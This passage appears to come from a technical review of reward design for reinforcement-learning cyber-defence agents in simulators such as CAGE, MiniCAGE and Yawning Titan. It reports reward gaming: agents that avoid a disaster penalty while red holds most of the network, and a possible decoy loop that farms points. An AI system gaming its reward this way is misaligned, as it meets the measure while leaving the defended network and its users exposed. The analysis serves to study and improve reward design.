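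Whether the reward was positive or negative made little difference to performance. Episodes have a fixed length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step raises every policy's total equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the clean bonus, which turned it into a penalty for any compromise, and the agents did about as well as before. Agents trained with a dense reward of +1 for each clean machine performed much like those trained with the dense penalties.

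The advantage in MiniCAGE is far smaller, at about a tenth of a machine per step, and the measure counts a laptop and the operational server equally. The agents trained on dense rewards were also much weaker than the competition winner, as their heavy use of Restore showed. Bates and colleagues used the standard training settings without tuning them. Their MiniCAGE results are therefore good evidence about untuned agents but weak evidence about the best ones.

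### How often agents used free repairs

Neither the clean bonus nor the disaster penalty has a term for Restore, the action that resets a machine. Bates and colleagues report that MiniCAGE agents trained on them still restored fewer machines per 100-step episode, on average, than agents that lost a point for each Restore.

| Reward | Restores on user machines | Restores on servers | All Restores | Times red gained root access on a server | Impacts |
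|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bonus | 62.9 | 3.4 | 66.3 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Bonus and penalty | 62.9 | 12.3 | 75.2 | 6.7 | 2.56 |
| Disaster penalty | 6.7 | 21.9 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 4.93 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 16.3 | 69.3 | 85.6 | 29.9 | 0.03 |

Agents trained with the clean bonus fought red on the user machines, where a reset interrupts one person, while those trained with the CAGE 2 reward fought on the servers. Bates and colleagues attribute the focus on servers to the relative sizes of the penalties, which make a Restore worthwhile ten times sooner on a server than on a user machine. They also suggest that the CAGE 2 reward may favour giving up the enterprise servers to keep red there, which few operators would accept.

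Still, 66 Restores in 100 steps does not fit the "sparing use" of costly actions that the paper's abstract describes, and no organisation could reset a machine on two steps out of three. In Yawning Titan the contrast disappears. When red moved first, agents trained on the clean bonus restored a machine on all 100 steps, while those trained on the engineered reward, which deducts half a point for each restore, did so on 81. When blue moved first, the clean-bonus agents placed decoys on 99 steps out of 100. With no penalty for acting, each agent found the most useful action and repeated it. That was optimal in this simulator, where repairs do not interrupt anyone, but it would be unworkable on a real network.

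### Where sparse rewards failed

The disaster penalty produced the worst defenders in both simulators. In Yawning Titan it applies only when every machine has fallen, so an agent can avoid the penalty by holding one machine and abandoning the rest. In a clear case of specification gaming, agents trained on it with red moving first and decoys available averaged the maximum reward of 0.0 while red held an average of 9.3 machines, most of the network.

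In MiniCAGE, the same kind of reward penalises only disruption of the operational server, yet agents trained with it suffered more disruptions than any others. Bates and colleagues explain that as an agent improves and prevents most disruptions, it seldom receives the penalty and has little left to learn from.

The clean bonus gives no reward once red has left the user subnet, whether red holds one enterprise server or is shutting down the factory, so the agent then has no direct reason to limit the damage. Consistent with this, agents trained on the clean bonus allowed about nine times as many Impacts as those trained on the CAGE 2 reward. In the worst 5% of results, red held 3.1 machines per step against agents trained on the clean bonus and 2.0 against those trained on the CAGE 2 reward.

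The clean bonus can also be too rare to learn from. On 50 machines with the alternating order, red held 27 machines on average against clean-bonus agents, but the best of the 25 runs kept this to 0.94, so a nearly perfect defence existed that most runs never found. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards work well here partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, which lets the agent receive the bonus from the beginning. A defender that started in the middle of an intrusion would not have that advantage.

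### Measures reported beside the score

A simpler response to a flawed score is to publish other measures with it. Singh and colleagues did this for their CAGE 4 defenders. They report the share of machines that are clean, the share on which red has not gained root access, the mean time to recover a machine and the number of Impacts. They also divide repairs into useful and wasted ones, depending on whether the machine was compromised, which gives a recovery precision:

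$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{useful recoveries}}{\text{useful recoveries} + \text{wasted recoveries}}$$

Two of their defenders had similar scores but very different precision. One, trained with ordinary multi-agent learning, scored −179.8 with a precision of 0.27. The other, H-MARL Meta, which learns when to investigate and when to repair, scored −181.62 with a precision of 0.61. Given how much scores vary between episodes, a difference of about 1.8 points over 100 episodes is well within chance. Precision would be more useful to an operator choosing between the two, because it shows that the first wastes about seven in ten of its repairs and the second about four in ten.

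A third defender kept the largest share of machines clean, 85%, but had the worst score, −255.56. Frequent resets could produce both results, because they remove intruders but also stop people from working.

Precision does not account for infected machines that a defender leaves alone, so a defender that repaired one obviously infected machine per episode and ignored the rest would have a precision of 1. Rice and colleagues found that precision also depends on whether repairs are checked against the network's true state or against the evidence the defender had seen. Singh and colleagues left adding these measures to the reward for future work. An agent could then learn to exploit them, which training does not encourage while they are only reported.

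### Rewards written by a language model

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used a language model to set the reward values. They worked in Cyberwheel, a different simulator, with a 15-machine network and a defender that can only place decoys, remove them or do nothing. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a reward table written by human experts and asked for a more "proactive" defender. The experts' table subtracted 20 points for each decoy. The model's first version added 20 points for each one, and its second, written after a further request, subtracted 5.

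The model also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the values attached to the attacker's actions, which feed into the defender's reward. Mukherjee and colleagues judged the trained defenders by how long they delayed the attacker's first Impact. In 95% of episodes, the delay was longer than the number of steps shown in the table.

| Defender's reward | Experts' attacker values | "Stealthy" values | "Aggressive" values |
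|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' table (−20 per decoy) | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| First model version (+20) | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Second model version (−5) | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Rewarding decoy placement led to more decoys but little extra delay. Under this reward, an agent could also gain points from a useless loop of placing and removing a decoy, because placing it earned 20 points and removing it lost 10, not counting smaller recurring amounts. The paper does not report any agent doing this.

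Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the values in the defender's reward across their nine cases, and the attacker followed the same script in all of them. The experiment therefore cannot support their conclusion that a defender should switch policy according to the attacker it meets. Each figure is also based on the two or three fastest attacks out of 50.

However, judging the defenders by delay instead of by their own rewards was sound, because an agent that gains 20 points per decoy will have a higher total than one that loses points for them, regardless of which defends better.

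Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, gave the language model a much smaller role, using it only during training. They periodically described recent intrusions in CAGE 1 and 2 to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and asked how to treat each affected machine. If the agent later chose a recommended action on a newly compromised machine, it received a bonus of at most 0.01 points.

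They compared this with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each situation $o$ a value $\Phi(o)$, here lower when more important machines are compromised, and the agent receives the change in value at each step. With $\gamma$ as the discount on future rewards, the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps collapse to the two ends:

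$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(o_T) - \Phi(o_0)$$

Intermediate changes cancel out, so an agent cannot gain reward by repeating a cycle of actions, as it could when decoys earned a reward. Martinez and colleagues' own bonus does not guarantee this, but it can add at most one point to a 100-step episode. An agent that follows a recommendation to use Restore still loses at least 0.99 points.

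| Mean loss after training | PPO | Best potential-based version | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | 25.9 | 34.4 | 22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 27.7 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | 21.5 | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 30.4 | 34.2 | 28.6 |

The advice helped most early in training. A third of the way through on CAGE 2, it had cut losses to B-line from 89.7 to 61.3 points. The final differences on CAGE 2 are small for evaluations of only 20 episodes, and the 2022 winner still did better against both attackers. How much the language model contributed is also unclear, because a fixed rule recommended Restore with the full bonus whenever the model's latest answer left out a newly compromised machine, and the study did not test that rule alone.

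### Security and availability as separate objectives

The rewards described so far all add security and disruption into one number, which fixes the trade-off between them before training begins. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) separates them into two objectives. The first is the usual CAGE 2 reward. The second, "sign of life", counts how many network ports a simulated user can reach on a randomly chosen machine. The experiments used a CAGE 2 network enlarged to nine user machines and six enterprise servers, with 512-step episodes against the Meander attacker.

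They then trained eleven defenders with a version of PPO that tracks each objective separately, shifting a tenth of the weight from one objective to the other with each defender. Three of the eleven illustrate the trade-off between the two objectives.

| Weight on defence / user access | Points lost on defence | User access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 / 1 | 4,577 | 5,498 |

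The second defender gives users twice as much access as the first but loses 472 more points on defence. The third gives only 14% more access than the second and loses another 3,417 points, largely because red disrupts the operational server. An operator who saw these figures could weigh access against defence when choosing a defender, which a single total would not allow.

The access measure includes ports that blue opens by starting extra services, and the only services blue can start in CAGE 2 are decoys. A defender could therefore raise "user access" by filling the network with decoys that nobody needs, and by never using Restore, which deletes them. Some of the apparent gain in availability may come from these decoys.

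Training a separate defender for every weighting is also slow. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried a single network that takes the desired result on each objective as an input, but its behavior changed little when they changed those inputs. They attribute this to the game's randomness, which makes it hard to distinguish a good policy from a lucky episode with that method.

In another test, they split the CAGE 2 reward into two equally weighted objectives, one for red's access and one for Impacts and Restores. This left the overall goal unchanged, but the agent learned about 30% faster and finished with a reward about 17% higher.

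### Changing the training reward or the score

All the altered rewards above apply to training, while a competition ranks the finished policy by its own score. If $\pi_r$ is the policy that results from training on reward $r$, and $S$ is the competition score, an entrant who wants to win looks for

$$\max_r\; S(\pi_r)$$

A better training reward therefore helps an entrant only if it raises $S$. Bates and colleagues' MiniCAGE agents show how a training reward can fail to do this. The agents were also scored with the CAGE 2 reward, whichever reward they had trained on.

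| Training reward | Compromised machines per step | Mean loss per step, CAGE 2 reward | Median loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bonus | 1.29 | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| Bonus and penalty | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Of these three kinds of agent, the one trained with the clean bonus left the fewest machines compromised but had the highest mean loss. CAGE 2 ranked entries by mean loss, so an entrant who had trained all three would have submitted the one that left the most machines compromised.

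That entrant might have been right. The clean-bonus agents lost 137 points per episode, and their 66 Restores account for only about half of that. Most of the rest probably came from the operational server, which they restored only 0.38 times per episode. If the 10-point penalty for an Impact continues until blue restores the server, as the Alan Turing Institute's guide describes, a few neglected disruptions would be enough to cause that loss. An operator might well prefer the defender with more compromised machines and almost no disruption of the factory. Whoever chooses the score has to decide first which defender is better and can't leave that to the training method.

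Changing the official score gives every entrant a reason to respond. In 2022, a team could have added a small penalty for pointless Remove actions to its own training, but this would not have improved its ranking. Adding the same penalty to the official score would have affected every team, but it would also have made new results incomparable with old ones.

Agents may still learn poorly from a corrected score, so entrants may need a different reward for training. Agents trained with every CAGE 2 penalty divided by ten did far worse against Meander, even though this change would not affect the ranking of any set of defenders.
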